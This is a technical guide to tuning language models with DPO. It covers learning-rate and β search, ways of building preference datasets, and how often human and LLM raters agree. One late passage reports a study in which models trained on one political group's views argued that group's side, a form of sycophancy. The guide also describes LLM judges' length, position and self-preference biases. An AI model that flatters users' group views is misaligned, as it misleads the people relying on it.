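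Run length doesn't explain why the best β rose from 0.01 to 0.04. At 8B on Dolci, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ had a regret of 0.287 with β = 0.01 and 1.00 with β = 0.04, so β made a difference there. The UltraFeedback runs also differed in cutting sequences off at 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096. Training on 60,000 pairs drawn at random from Dolci would show how much of the reversal comes from run length. Until someone does that, a developer who moves to a much smaller or larger dataset should expect to change the learning rate, even if the new pairs resemble the old ones.

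### Which score should decide?

Loss on held-out preference pairs is the selection method that takes the least compute, because it needs no generation and no judge, but it did only about as well as choosing at random. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out Dolci pairs gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed tests, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst of all for chat.

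Part of the trouble is that loss values from runs with different β are not comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates within each β. The correlation between low loss and a high score on all eleven benchmarks then ran from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B, and was 0.05 to 0.33 at the sizes in between. The share of training pairs that the policy orders correctly, which many trainers log as reward accuracy, doesn't depend on β in this way. Its correlation with the benchmarks was 0.95 and 1.00 at the two smallest sizes, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 at the larger ones. Both loss and reward accuracy are computed on responses already in a dataset, so neither measures the text that the trained model writes.

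An earlier search by the same group qualifies this verdict. It used an optimiser to minimise validation loss directly, with 20 runs per model size. The lowest-loss run had an average regret of 0.39 on the chat benchmarks but only 0.16 on the fixed tests. At 14B it was the best run across all eleven benchmarks combined, but at 1.7B it came 16th out of 18 for chat. These runs started from SFT checkpoints trained with a different loss and covered a wider range of settings, so their regrets are not directly comparable with those of the main grids. Validation loss may be useful to a developer who cares only about fixed tests, but not to one who cares about chat quality.

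The four chat benchmarks ranked the settings similarly, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size. For pairs of fixed tests, the average was −0.10 to 0.27. The correlations between fixed tests also varied more than unrelated rankings would be expected to, which suggests that some of these tests improve with settings that make others worse. If the tests barely responded to DPO, their rankings would be mostly noise, and with 10 to 18 settings the correlations would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.33. The measured standard deviation was 0.37 to 0.64.

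The conflict between the fixed tests and chat matters most in practice. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times the best rate for chat, so a developer has to decide how much quality on one to trade for quality on the other. An average over all eleven benchmarks hides this trade-off and favours the fixed tests, which make up seven of the eleven. When Mahadik and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, the best rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ at 4B and from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 8B.

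Chat benchmarks can agree without measuring quality, since LLM judges can share a bias, but the agreement doesn't seem to come from the quirks of one judge. Mahadik and colleagues had both Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B judge the same responses, and the two judges' rankings of the nine settings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models of 1.7B and larger. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, so the best chat setting for that model depends on the judge, and a model that small is a poor stand-in for a larger one. A single chat benchmark can also be misleading. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval ranking correlated negatively with the other three, which agreed closely with one another.

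### Saving compute with partial runs

A developer can compare settings without completing every run. After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the ranking of settings on all eleven benchmarks had correlations with the final ranking of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led after 600 updates was also the best at the end, whereas the one carried over from 1.7B was close to the worst. On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at 30% of the run had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final ones.

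Stopping much earlier is risky. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation fell to 0.08 at about 20% of the run before it recovered. On Dolci, the chat rankings of the 8B and 14B models after 200 updates predicted the final order poorly. These scores all come from full-length runs interrupted partway, while the learning rate was still high. A separate short run would decay its learning rate to zero within those 600 updates, so the evidence supports pausing long runs but not replacing them with short ones.

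Mahadik and colleagues also compared five methods for deciding which settings to try next. Testing these with real training would have taken thousands of runs, so they fitted interpolation models to the logged results and ran each method 25 times on the interpolated results. They used four such models to check that the outcome did not depend on the choice of interpolation model. The table shows the gain over random search in the average standardised chat score.

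| Method | How it searches | Gain over random search |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws settings at random and trains each to the end | – |
| TPE | Models where good and bad results have occurred, and proposes settings typical of the good ones | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| CQR | Predicts a range of likely scores for untried settings and chooses from those predictions | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| ASHA | Starts many runs and stops about the weaker half after 400, 800 and 1,600 updates | 0.01 to 0.08 |
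| BOHB | Combines model-based proposals with early stopping | 0.03 to 0.10 |

These gains required a budget of roughly 16 full runs, about as many as the whole grid contained for one of the larger models. Only CQR's gain was statistically clear under all four interpolation models. With a budget of about two full runs, no method beat random search, because the budget ran out before the methods had learned anything. With the larger budget, random search reached an average standardised score of about 1, so the other methods improved an already decent choice by up to a sixth of a standard deviation.

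Some individual differences are larger than the averages. With one of the interpolation models, ASHA and BOHB gained 0.29 and 0.24 at 14B, where each run takes a lot of compute, but almost nothing at 1.7B. However, leaving evaluation out of the budgets favours these two methods, because they have to score unfinished runs as well as finished ones.

### Unequal tuning and the variants of DPO

If one choice of β or learning rate can reduce performance this much, a comparison between DPO and a new variant can depend on which method was tuned better. Mahadik and colleagues credit earlier work, including the 2024 SimPO paper, with showing that DPO depends on the joint choice of learning rate and β. A fair DPO baseline therefore needs a search over both, on the model and data used in the comparison.

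*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* compared DPO with seven alternatives after a hyperparameter search for each, using 651 GPU-days. DPO, SimPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed margin) and ORPO (which scores a response by its odds and needs no reference model) have *pairwise* losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, have losses with terms that push each response's score up or down separately, which the paper calls *pointwise*.

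For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the best length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.8% for DPO, 27.7% for SimPO, 28.2% for IPO and 28.3% for ORPO, each with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The pointwise methods reached 20.8% to 23.2%. At 3B, all eight methods were within about a point of one another. According to the paper, every method did about as well as DPO or worse, which fits the AlpacaEval scores given the standard errors. The evidence for SimPO over DPO is somewhat stronger on Arena-Hard, where SimPO scored highest with both Llama 3.1 8B (21.5%, against 19.0% for DPO) and Mistral 7B.

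The same experiments show how easily tuning could have changed the ranking of methods. ORPO normally has no β inside its preference term, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Adding a β and tuning it raised the 8B model's win rate by 3.5 points. Without this change, ORPO would have scored about 24.8%, below DPO instead of narrowly above it. ASFT gained 8.3 points from the same change. For comparison, β-DPO's reported gain over ordinary DPO on an 8B Llama model was three points.

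The search was not perfectly equal here either. At 8B, DPO had 18 settings and ORPO had 24, but SimPO had only seven, all with the same learning rate and with the ratio γ/β at the 0.5 that its inventors recommend. The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If all of a method's settings were equally good and each score carried an independent error of 0.8 points, the best of 24 would beat the best of seven by about half a point on average. That is most of ORPO's lead over SimPO, but far too little to explain the gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups. The recommended ratio also carries over poorly. It was the best one for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, but for mathematics the best ratios were 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-14B.

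New methods keep adding settings. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modify the DPO loss to use how much higher the chosen response was rated than the rejected one, and add a coefficient for how far to trust the ratings. They tried five values of the coefficient on Zephyr-7B, reused the best on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and report higher average win rates than for DPO, IPO and SimPO. Reusing the value puts the new method, if anything, at a disadvantage on Llama and Mistral, because it wasn't tuned for them. The comparison on Zephyr is informative only to the extent that DPO's β and learning rate were given as many tries.

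### A procedure for choosing settings

For a run with AdamW, the standard loss, a batch size of 128 and one pass over the data, the evidence supports something like the following.

1. Decide what counts as better before training anything. For a chat model, average several judged benchmarks and set a limit on how far each important fixed test may fall below the SFT checkpoint. Log the validation loss, but don't choose by it.
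2. Search the learning rate and β together, on the target model and the target data. Nearly all the best DPO settings above have rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β between 0.003 and 0.1. Four rates (5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with three values of β (0.003, 0.01 and 0.05) make a reasonable first grid of 12. If one pass is only a few hundred updates, shift the rates upwards.
3. Give every run the schedule of a full run, pause it at 30%, and score it. Then finish only the best four. This takes the equivalent of 6.4 full runs in place of 12, plus the extra evaluation.
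4. If the winner is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid in that direction and repeat the comparison. Many of the winners in both studies were at an edge, which leaves their true optimum unknown.
5. Train the best two settings again with a new random seed, and compare them on prompts that played no part in the search, with a second judge. If they change places, the difference between them is probably noise, and the one that does less damage on the fixed tests is the safer choice.

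A developer who can do only one training run should start from a published recipe for a similar model and a similar number of updates. If two learning rates seem plausible, the developer should use the lower one, because a rate that is too high does more damage than one that is too low.

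## How is a preference dataset built from model generations?

In most recent preference datasets, language models write the responses and another model rates them. The developer chooses the prompts, the number of responses to sample for each, the rule that turns ratings into pairs, and the filters. These choices determine how many pairs a run trains on and how much the responses in each pair differ, so they affect training as much as the optimiser settings do.

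### Prompts

Prompts are taken from real chatbot conversations or older training sets, or written by language models. UltraFeedback draws on public collections such as FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA, according to *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025).

Merging several sources brings in duplicates. Djuhera and colleagues compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each prompt and, when several pairs share a hash, keep the pair whose chosen response has the highest reward-model score. An exact hash misses prompts that differ only by a comma, so a stricter pipeline also compares prompts by similarity. If copies of a prompt end up in both the training and held-out data, accuracy on the held-out pairs will be misleadingly high.

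Benchmark contamination is a related problem. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which is also a benchmark, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may have seen some of the test questions with the better answer marked. The usual remedy is to drop any prompt that shares a long run of words with a test item.

### Responses and ratings

A developer needs at least two different responses per prompt. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives the same response every time. Higher temperatures produce more variety, and eventually more mistakes. Using a pool of models also adds variety, but some of it is in style and unrelated to quality. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine both methods in *AIR*. For each prompt, they take four high-temperature responses from the model they want to train and four from a pool of other open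 models. An LLM judge then gives each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9.

Sampling more responses per prompt widens the gap between the best and worst scores, with diminishing returns. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two samples, 2.1 with four, 2.8 with eight and 3.5 with sixteen. Each doubling also doubles the number of responses to generate and rate.

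When a rating scale has only ten possible scores, two responses often tie, which leaves no preferred response for the pair. A reward model's decimal scores almost never tie, but a difference in the third decimal place may not reflect a difference in quality. A developer can drop tied responses or rate them again, but breaking ties at random adds pairs whose labels carry no information.

### Four responses and three pairing rules

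Suppose a judge scores four responses to the prompt "Why does bread rise?" on a scale from 0 to 9. Response A is clear and correct (9), B is correct but rambling (7), C contains a small error (6) and D gives the wrong explanation (4). The table shows the preference pairs that three common rules produce from these scores.

| Rule | Pairs from this prompt (chosen over rejected) | Score gaps | Average gap | Pairs from 60,000 such prompts |
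|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | 5 | 5.0 | 60,000 |
| Best against random | A over one of B, C and D | 2, 3 or 5 | 3.3 | 60,000 |
| All ordered pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | 2, 3, 5, 1, 3, 2 | 2.7 | 360,000 |

The order of the average gaps is typical. With four normally distributed scores, the expected gaps are 2.1, 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations. Once the pairs exist, the standard DPO loss does not take the size of the gap into account. It uses only which response won, so A over D gets the same label as B over C.

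Pairing the best response with a random other one keeps more variety among the rejected responses than pairing it with the worst. The common binarised version of UltraFeedback uses the first method, and so does *Tulu 3*. The film-review experiment in the original DPO paper used all ordered pairs of responses.

Taking all ordered pairs puts each response in three pairs, so one pass over the dataset is closer to three passes over the text. With a batch size of 128, that pass takes about 2,800 updates instead of 469. B is chosen in two of its pairs and rejected in the third, so some of its updates partly cancel. A learning rate that suits one pairing rule may be wrong for another. The developer also has to keep pairs that share a prompt together when splitting off a validation set.

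A minimum score gap removes the closest pairs. In the example, a minimum of 2 removes only B over C. If B and C had tied at 7, the all-pairs rule would have produced five pairs without a threshold. A threshold also removes a prompt from the dataset if every model answers it equally well or equally badly, because the prompt then yields no pairs.

### How large should the gap be?

A larger score gap between two responses makes a wrong label less likely, which is the argument for pairing the best response with the worst. He et al. tested this by sorting pairs into three groups by score gap and training the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model on equal-sized samples from each. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average over several benchmarks, beating pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points.

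He and colleagues attribute this to pairs with small gaps being noisy and pairs with large gaps being too easy. The large-gap pairs may also differ in other ways. A gap of 4 on this scale requires a rejected response with a score of 5 or less, and such responses may come disproportionately from the weaker models in the pool, which have recognisable habits.

In the bread example, their preferred range would keep A over B, A over C, B over D and C over D, and drop the best-against-worst pair. They also recommend a chosen response with a score of at least 8, which leaves only the first two. (How much the quality of the chosen response matters is a separate dispute.)

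He and colleagues also filter prompts. They sample five responses to each prompt from different models, score them, and prefer prompts where the variance of the scores is at most 1.5. Models trained on these prompts scored 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained on higher-variance prompts. They also scored 2.2 points higher on average than models trained on prompts that two LLM judges had given the top quality rating.

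This partly repeats the gap result, because five whole-number scores with a variance of 1.5 or less can't be more than 3 points apart. The filter therefore excludes every large-gap pair among those five responses. The bread prompt, with a variance of 3.25, would fall into the group that He and colleagues avoid.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, give another reason not to maximise the gap. The two responses in a pair differ in quality, but also in length, wording and format, and the loss rewards all of these differences alike. They therefore score each pair by how much quality difference it contains relative to its total difference:

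$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

Here r_Δ is the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, e_Δ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

Huang and Goyal compared ways of making pairs by training small Llama models from 2024 or earlier on responses to the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For one dataset, Gemma-2-9B generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst as the pair. Another dataset paired one response from Gemma with one from a 7B Mistral model, and the same reward model labelled them. The mixed pairs had a larger average reward gap but gave worse results. Llama-3.2-1B won 24.6% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons after training on the Gemma pairs and 20.0% after training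 on the mixed ones. But pairs from Mistral alone gave 19.4%, so using a single source does not by itself ensure better results.

Across a larger set of runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to build training pairs, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from the responses already sampled. When the responses came from Llama-3.2-1B itself, this reduced the average reward gap by 15% compared with pairing the best response with the worst, but it nearly halved the difference in log-probability. For that model, they report better results than with the original pairs in every setting they tried. The method requires no new responses, only the reference model's log-probabilities, which DPO already computes for the pairs it trains on.

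### Four widely used datasets

The four datasets below show how practice has moved from human comparisons to automatic ones.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 170,000 pairs | Anthropic's own language models | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 pairs | Many open and proprietary models, including on-policy responses | Mainly GPT-4o |
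| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | About 260,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker model, or a pool of models | Model strength, or a GPT judge |

HH-RLHF is the dialogue dataset from the original DPO experiments. Crowdworkers talked to a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the better one. Some asked for help with a task, and others tried to provoke harmful replies. The labels show only which reply the crowdworker preferred, so a developer can't later set a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected replies or use another pairing rule.

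UltraFeedback keeps several rated responses for each prompt, so different projects have derived different sets of pairs from it. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Djuhera and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary. They also cite agreement of only 59 to 68% between GPT-4 and human raters. In the first release, some responses that GPT-4 had criticised harshly mistakenly had the highest possible overall score. The maintainers later corrected this, but pairs derived from the old scores can still contain the error.

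The Tülu 3 mixture combines more than seven smaller datasets, including UltraFeedback and prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. About 12% of the mixture is not in English, compared with 1 to 4% of the other open datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined. It has no quality scores or task labels for individual pairs, so reusing part of it takes extra work. The count in the table is slightly higher than the 271,409 pairs that the 8B model trained on.

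Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the newest of the four, belongs to Olmo 3. Many of its pairs use delta learning, while others come from a pool of models with a GPT model as judge. Ettinger and colleagues also added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths so that training would encourage concise replies.

### An audit of five open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 mixture and three other datasets. The first of the three is a mix compiled for ORPO, a relative of DPO. The second, HelpSteer2, has human ratings, which the researchers averaged to make preference pairs. The third, Code-Preference-Pairs, matches working programs with copies that contain deliberately inserted bugs.

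Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled the task, difficulty and clarity of every prompt, and a separate 8B reward model scored both responses. Requests for information were the largest category in all four general datasets, at 38 to 51% of prompts. The share of mathematics prompts varied much more, from 3% in HelpSteer2 and 4% in UltraFeedback to 17% in the Tülu 3 mixture and 29% in the ORPO mix. Llama rated over 75% of prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where it rated 35% average or worse.

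In the four general datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. The share of wrong labels may be different, because the reward model also makes mistakes. It isn't fully independent either, since its training data included UltraFeedback.

Removing the disputed pairs nevertheless helped. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8B Llama and a 7B Qwen2.5 model on each dataset with and without them. Average scores rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although each filtered dataset was smaller. Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap did not work as well. On HelpSteer3, that filter lowered the two models' averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points, while removing disputed pairs raised them by 0.7 and 0.4. The gap filter also discarded about 60% of the pairs, so fewer updates may explain part of its poor result. (The paper has a similar comparison on the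 pooled datasets, but the scores for one filter match those of a different dataset on every benchmark, which looks like a copying error.)

UltraMix is the dataset that Djuhera and colleagues built from these labels.

1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy, and with a chosen response that the reward model preferred.
2. They dropped the quarter of these pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For the code dataset, they kept only the top fifth, so that programming would not dominate.
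3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, because the strict filters had hurt those scores.
5. They added 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems, this time accepting prompts of average quality if the chosen response scored well.

The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks. The update counts assume one pair per prompt and the batch size of 128 that Djuhera and colleagues used.

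| Training data | Pairs | Updates in one pass | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 | 2,132 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 | 345 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 469 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | About 55,000 | 430 | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 83 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
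| UltraMix | About 190,000 | 1,484 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The ranking of the five original datasets is hard to interpret. Every run in the table used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one pass, so training on the Tülu 3 mixture took 25 times as many updates as training on HelpSteer2. At that learning rate, HelpSteer2's 83 updates can hardly change the model. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best setting for one dataset can be the worst for another, so a fair ranking would need a separate search for each dataset's best setting.

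UltraMix's lead over the Tülu 3 mixture is better evidence, because training on UltraMix used fewer updates and the settings came from Tülu 3. UltraMix also led by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 mixture, so the result mostly shows the value of removing poor pairs from that mixture and adding some better ones.

Benchmark contamination probably explains little of UltraMix's lead. The recipe doesn't remove test questions, and one of the largest gains was on TruthfulQA. But excluding TruthfulQA only reduces the lead on Llama from 2.1 to 1.7 points, and training Llama on UltraFeedback alone raised its TruthfulQA score less than training it on code did. A bigger limitation is that all 14 benchmarks are fixed tests, which can favour different choices than judged chat benchmarks do. These tests barely measure helpfulness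 in conversation, which UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were meant to improve.

It is less clear which step of the recipe matters. Llama's average rose by 0.7 points with the last 3,000 pairs, a surprisingly large gain for 1.6% of the data. But according to the composition Djuhera and colleagues report, that step also removed nearly 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added almost 12,000 from the Tülu 3 mixture. Filtering also had inconsistent effects. Removing disputed pairs from the Tülu 3 mixture raised Llama's score to 54.94, but a pooled dataset with only that filter scored 51.74. The pool may have contained too much code, though Djuhera and colleagues don't test this.

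### How many pairs, and how many prompts?

A few thousand pairs can make a clear difference. Chen et al. got most of their improvement from the first 10,000 pairs. He et al. raised the 8B Tülu 3 model's average from 34.0 to 40.4 with 14,000 ordinary pairs, and to 45.7 with 14,000 pairs that followed all their recommendations. Of the 5.3-point difference, 1.8 points came from asking the judge for scores in a simpler way and 3.5 from the choice of prompts and pairs. The preference for moderate gaps accounted for only about half a point of that 3.5.

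These small datasets are quick to train on but may take a lot of work to produce, because the pairs are selected from a larger pool. Selecting 14,000 pairs can require generating and rating several times as many responses.

Large datasets are more useful when the model has to improve at many tasks. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs in a dataset matters more than their share of it. Mathematics makes up a larger share of the ORPO mix than of the Tülu 3 mixture, but the reported shares work out to about 13,000 mathematics pairs in the ORPO mix and 46,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture. Both models scored higher with the Tülu 3 mixture on MATH, a set of competition problems, which supports the suggestion. On the easier GSM8K, both scored higher with the ORPO mix.

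Adding new prompts seems to help more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. *Tulu 3* reports that performance improved as the number of distinct prompts grew, but that enlarging UltraFeedback with more pairs from the same responses left average performance about the same, possibly because the extra pairs mostly repeated known comparisons.

A developer who can generate a total of 240,000 responses can cover 60,000 prompts with four responses each or 30,000 prompts with eight. Generating eight widens the expected gap between the best and worst responses to a prompt by about 38%, but very large gaps don't seem to help. Covering 60,000 prompts is therefore probably better, unless the model rarely produces a good response to those prompts. In that case, many prompts would have no response worth choosing among only four.

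## What changes when the raters are people or models?

The DPO loss uses only the rater's choice between two responses and treats that choice as certain. People and models both get some comparisons wrong. Human errors are more scattered, so they mostly slow learning down, but a model can repeat the same error on thousands of pairs, and DPO then learns that error as if it were a preference.

### What a label costs

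Human labels are expensive enough to affect how developers collect data. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt, which is relatively cheap, and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. Annotators for the human dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If an annotator makes 20 choices an hour, each choice costs $1.40 to $4.50 in pay alone, and one choice for each of 60,000 prompts costs $84,000 to $270,000.

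An LLM judge needs one call to compare a pair of responses, or two to compare them in both orders. A reward model scores each response separately, so it needs eight passes for eight responses to a prompt, whereas a judge would need 28 calls to compare every pair once.

### How often do raters agree?

Three recent papers measured agreement on model responses. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, people and LLMs compared the same 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, three trained annotators scored each response. The table also includes the reward-model check by Djuhera and colleagues.

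| Who agrees with whom | What they judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with themselves | 75 comparisons, three days apart | 68% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| People with people | 300 pairs | Nearly 80% | *TaP* |
| People with LLMs | The same 300 pairs | Up to 90% | *TaP* |
| LLMs with LLMs | The same 300 pairs | Over 90% | *TaP* |
| All three trained annotators | Scores for single responses | 81% | *Play Favorites* |
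| A reward model with existing labels | Pairs in four open datasets | 70 to 80% | Djuhera and colleagues |

The self-agreement figure matters because a rater who changes their mind a third of the time can't agree closely with anyone else. People who had called one response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

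High agreement between people and LLMs doesn't prove that the LLMs are right. Suppose two people each pick the better response 89% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on about 80% of pairs, and a flawless judge would agree with each of them on 89%. The best human–LLM agreement in *TaP* is slightly above 89%. This may be due to chance or an unusually good annotator, or people and models may make some of the same mistakes.

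Measured agreement between raters also depends on which labels are counted and which pairs are compared. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that an often-quoted figure of about 80% agreement between LLMs and people leaves out ties and inconsistent labels. With those included, agreement fell to about 60%. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compared GPT-4's judgements with a reward model's labels and found that agreement depended on the rule used to select the pairs.

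Agreement between raters probably depends most on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, though not for preference. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven clearer tasks, people averaged 0.61 with one another, and all but the oldest LLM scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and those LLMs scored between 0.29 and 0.44. By contrast, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Raters whose scores correlate that closely can still order two similar responses differently, so this figure isn't comparable with agreement on pairs.

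### Errors that more ratings don't remove

Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Asking the same LLM again adds very little. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, and the two rounds agreed with an alpha of 0.99. Labels from Llama and a GPT model agreed with an alpha of 0.80, so a second model gives many of the same labels as the first.

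Length is the best-documented shared bias. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO on the same responses with two sets of labels, one from a GPT-4o judge and one that favoured the larger model's response. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on AlpacaEval 2. It also scored low there, which the paper attributes to the benchmark's length correction.

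*Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that both people and GPT-4o tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. By contrast, He and colleagues found no significant relation between length and their LLM judge's scores from 0 to 9. A developer can check for length bias by comparing the average response length at each score before making pairs.

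Position bias is easier to deal with. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o generally favoured the second response, while people showed no significant preference for either position. Suppose a judge picks the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the order is random, these labels are pure noise. But if a script always puts one model's response second, that model wins 60% of such pairs, and DPO will learn the characteristics of its responses. Zhang and colleagues ran their judge on each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the answers conflicted.

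Format bias means preferring headings, lists or bold text regardless of content. A developer can test for it by having the judge compare two versions of a response that have the same words but different formatting. Reversing the order of the responses won't reveal this bias, because the formatting moves with the response.

It is hard to tell whether a judge is biased towards its own outputs, since they may really be better. *Play Favorites* therefore uses the average of three human scores as a reference. This bias matters for DPO when the judge also writes some of the responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. If GPT-4 scores its own responses too highly, too many of them are labelled as chosen.

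### The same responses with different raters

A dataset can combine labels from people and models. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues proposed routing each pair to people or a model, whichever is likely to give the more useful label. They also released MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences in which raters often disagree.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 human annotators and gives less weight to labels from those who seem unreliable. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a 7B Mistral model. The gains held with a different LLM as evaluator.

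A method that learns from agreement can rate an annotator with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable, so these results don't show that the discounted annotators were careless. An LLM evaluator's judgements may also match the majority's tastes, in which case discounting the minority would raise the score even if the minority's labels were sincere.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether it matters who the raters are. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses that a model without safety training gave to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. People within each group also disagreed, with agreement (alpha) on toxicity between 0.33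 and 0.44.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Changing only the raters produced modest differences. Ratings from liberal participants improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than those from conservatives, and ratings from White participants improved it by 4.7 points more than those from Black participants. Ratings from women reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than those from men.

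They also report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote, and that a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a binary one. Dataset size may explain part of both results. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 ratings, so keeping every rating gives about three times as much data as using one majority vote per response. The binary version also had less data because it dropped neutral ratings. Unless the runs had equal numbers of updates, the models with larger datasets also trained for longer.

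On political questions, changing the raters can reverse a label. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained on the views of either Democrats or Republicans. For two posts asking for moral judgement, the models' closest training examples were the same survey question with opposite chosen answers, and each model argued for its own group's side. Two cases can't prove that those examples caused the models to disagree.

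### Community Alignment: recording disagreement

Most human preference datasets don't show whether annotators disagree. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2 at first contained only the mean of its five annotators' scores, and the individual scores were added later. HH has one annotator per prompt, as does PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with about 1,500 raters, so neither can show whether two people would choose differently.

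Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to record such differences. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the choices are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same responses. Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinion rather than guess what the company wanted, and they explained 44% of their choices. Each choice was between four responses, so pairing the chosen response with each of the other three gives nearly 700,000 preference pairs.

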